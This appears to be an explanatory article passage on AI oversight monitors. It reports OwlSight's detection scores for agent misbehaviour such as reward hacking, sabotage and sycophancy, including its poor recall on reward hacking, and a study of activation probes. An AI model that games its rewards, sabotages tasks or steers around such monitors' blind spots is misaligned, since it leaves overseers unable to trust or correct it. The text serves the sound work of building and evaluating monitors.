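OwlSight was trained on 17,812 queries about 8,796 traces. Yan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of negative cases it does not flag, times 100. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 25.

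When the description named a specific behaviour, OwlSight averaged 69.57 and the best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged 68.25. With broad descriptions such as "privacy leakage", the scores were 66.80 and 55.09. The general-purpose models were not trained for the task, but they are much larger. OwlSight's 1.32-point lead on specific descriptions could be due to chance, since the main result comes from a single training run and some behaviours had few test traces (137 for sabotage).

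OwlSight did badly on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. On specific descriptions, it scored 18.04, which is lower than random flagging can score, while a 20-billion-parameter guard model scored 43.93. On broad descriptions, OwlSight scored 40.89 and the best general model scored 57.60. One possible reason is that only 364 training queries described a specific form of reward hacking, compared with 1,000 for sabotage.

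On specific descriptions, OwlSight came first for all three behaviours with outcome-based labels. This ranking does not establish that the outcomes helped, because OwlSight also came first for four of the other eight behaviours, and Yan and colleagues did not train a version with trace-based labels for the same three. For following instructions, its winning score was only 38.78, equivalent to being right about 62% of the time on both positive and negative cases. An answer can meet a requirement that the reasoning never mentions, in which case the trace lacks the fact that decides the label.

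The timing problem recurs with long traces. Some of OwlSight's training traces exceed 260,000 tokens, but each has only one label per query. The team cuts each long trace into overlapping windows, scores up to four of them at each training step, and compares the average of the two highest scores with the label. The lower-scoring windows do not affect the weights, so harmless parts of a harmful trace can score low without penalty, as with the weighted loss.

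### What access to the original computation adds

An activation probe reads the computation that produced an answer, and no record of the text contains that computation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to it helps.

In the main experiment, four models judged whether the author of an online anecdote had behaved badly, and the user hinted at one of two answers. When a model gave the hinted answer, a monitor predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The label came from a second run without the hint, and the monitor never saw that run. OwlSight's rule requires this kind of controlled comparison for sycophancy.

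Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that was active only after the exchange had ended and could use the model's stored computations. The experimenters trained one monitor on the original run. They trained three others after the same model had reprocessed the exchange as a paraphrase, as a single block of text, or with an added system prompt.

The results are in AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Monitors of the original run averaged between 0.96 and 0.98 over five runs, depending on the model. Across all the experiments, they scored at most 0.014 higher than the best altered version. The monitors predicted the labels well from the exchange with the hint, even though the labels came from a run they never received.

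Much of this information was simple. A score based only on how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative reached 0.92 to 0.96. A weak preference suggests that the model would not have chosen the hinted answer without the hint.

Monitors with the original computation did best in cases where paraphrasing the question changed the label, often by a wider margin than in cases where the label stayed the same. The cases where it changed are close decisions, in which small changes of wording alter what the model would have answered without the hint. All the monitors did worse on these, and the simple preference score fell by as much as 0.275.

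Even the altered versions used activations from the model under observation, so the experiment does not compare probes with a separate guard model. But it suggests that running a copy of the chatbot over the transcript would recover most of the information a monitor can get from the original run. If so, the main advantage of a probe is that it does not need this second pass.

In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's access to the original computation may explain part of this, but the probe also drew on a larger model than the classifiers did, which could have the same effect. Oldfield and colleagues limited their models to two possible answers and turned off written reasoning, so the value of the original computation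 may differ for agents on long tasks.
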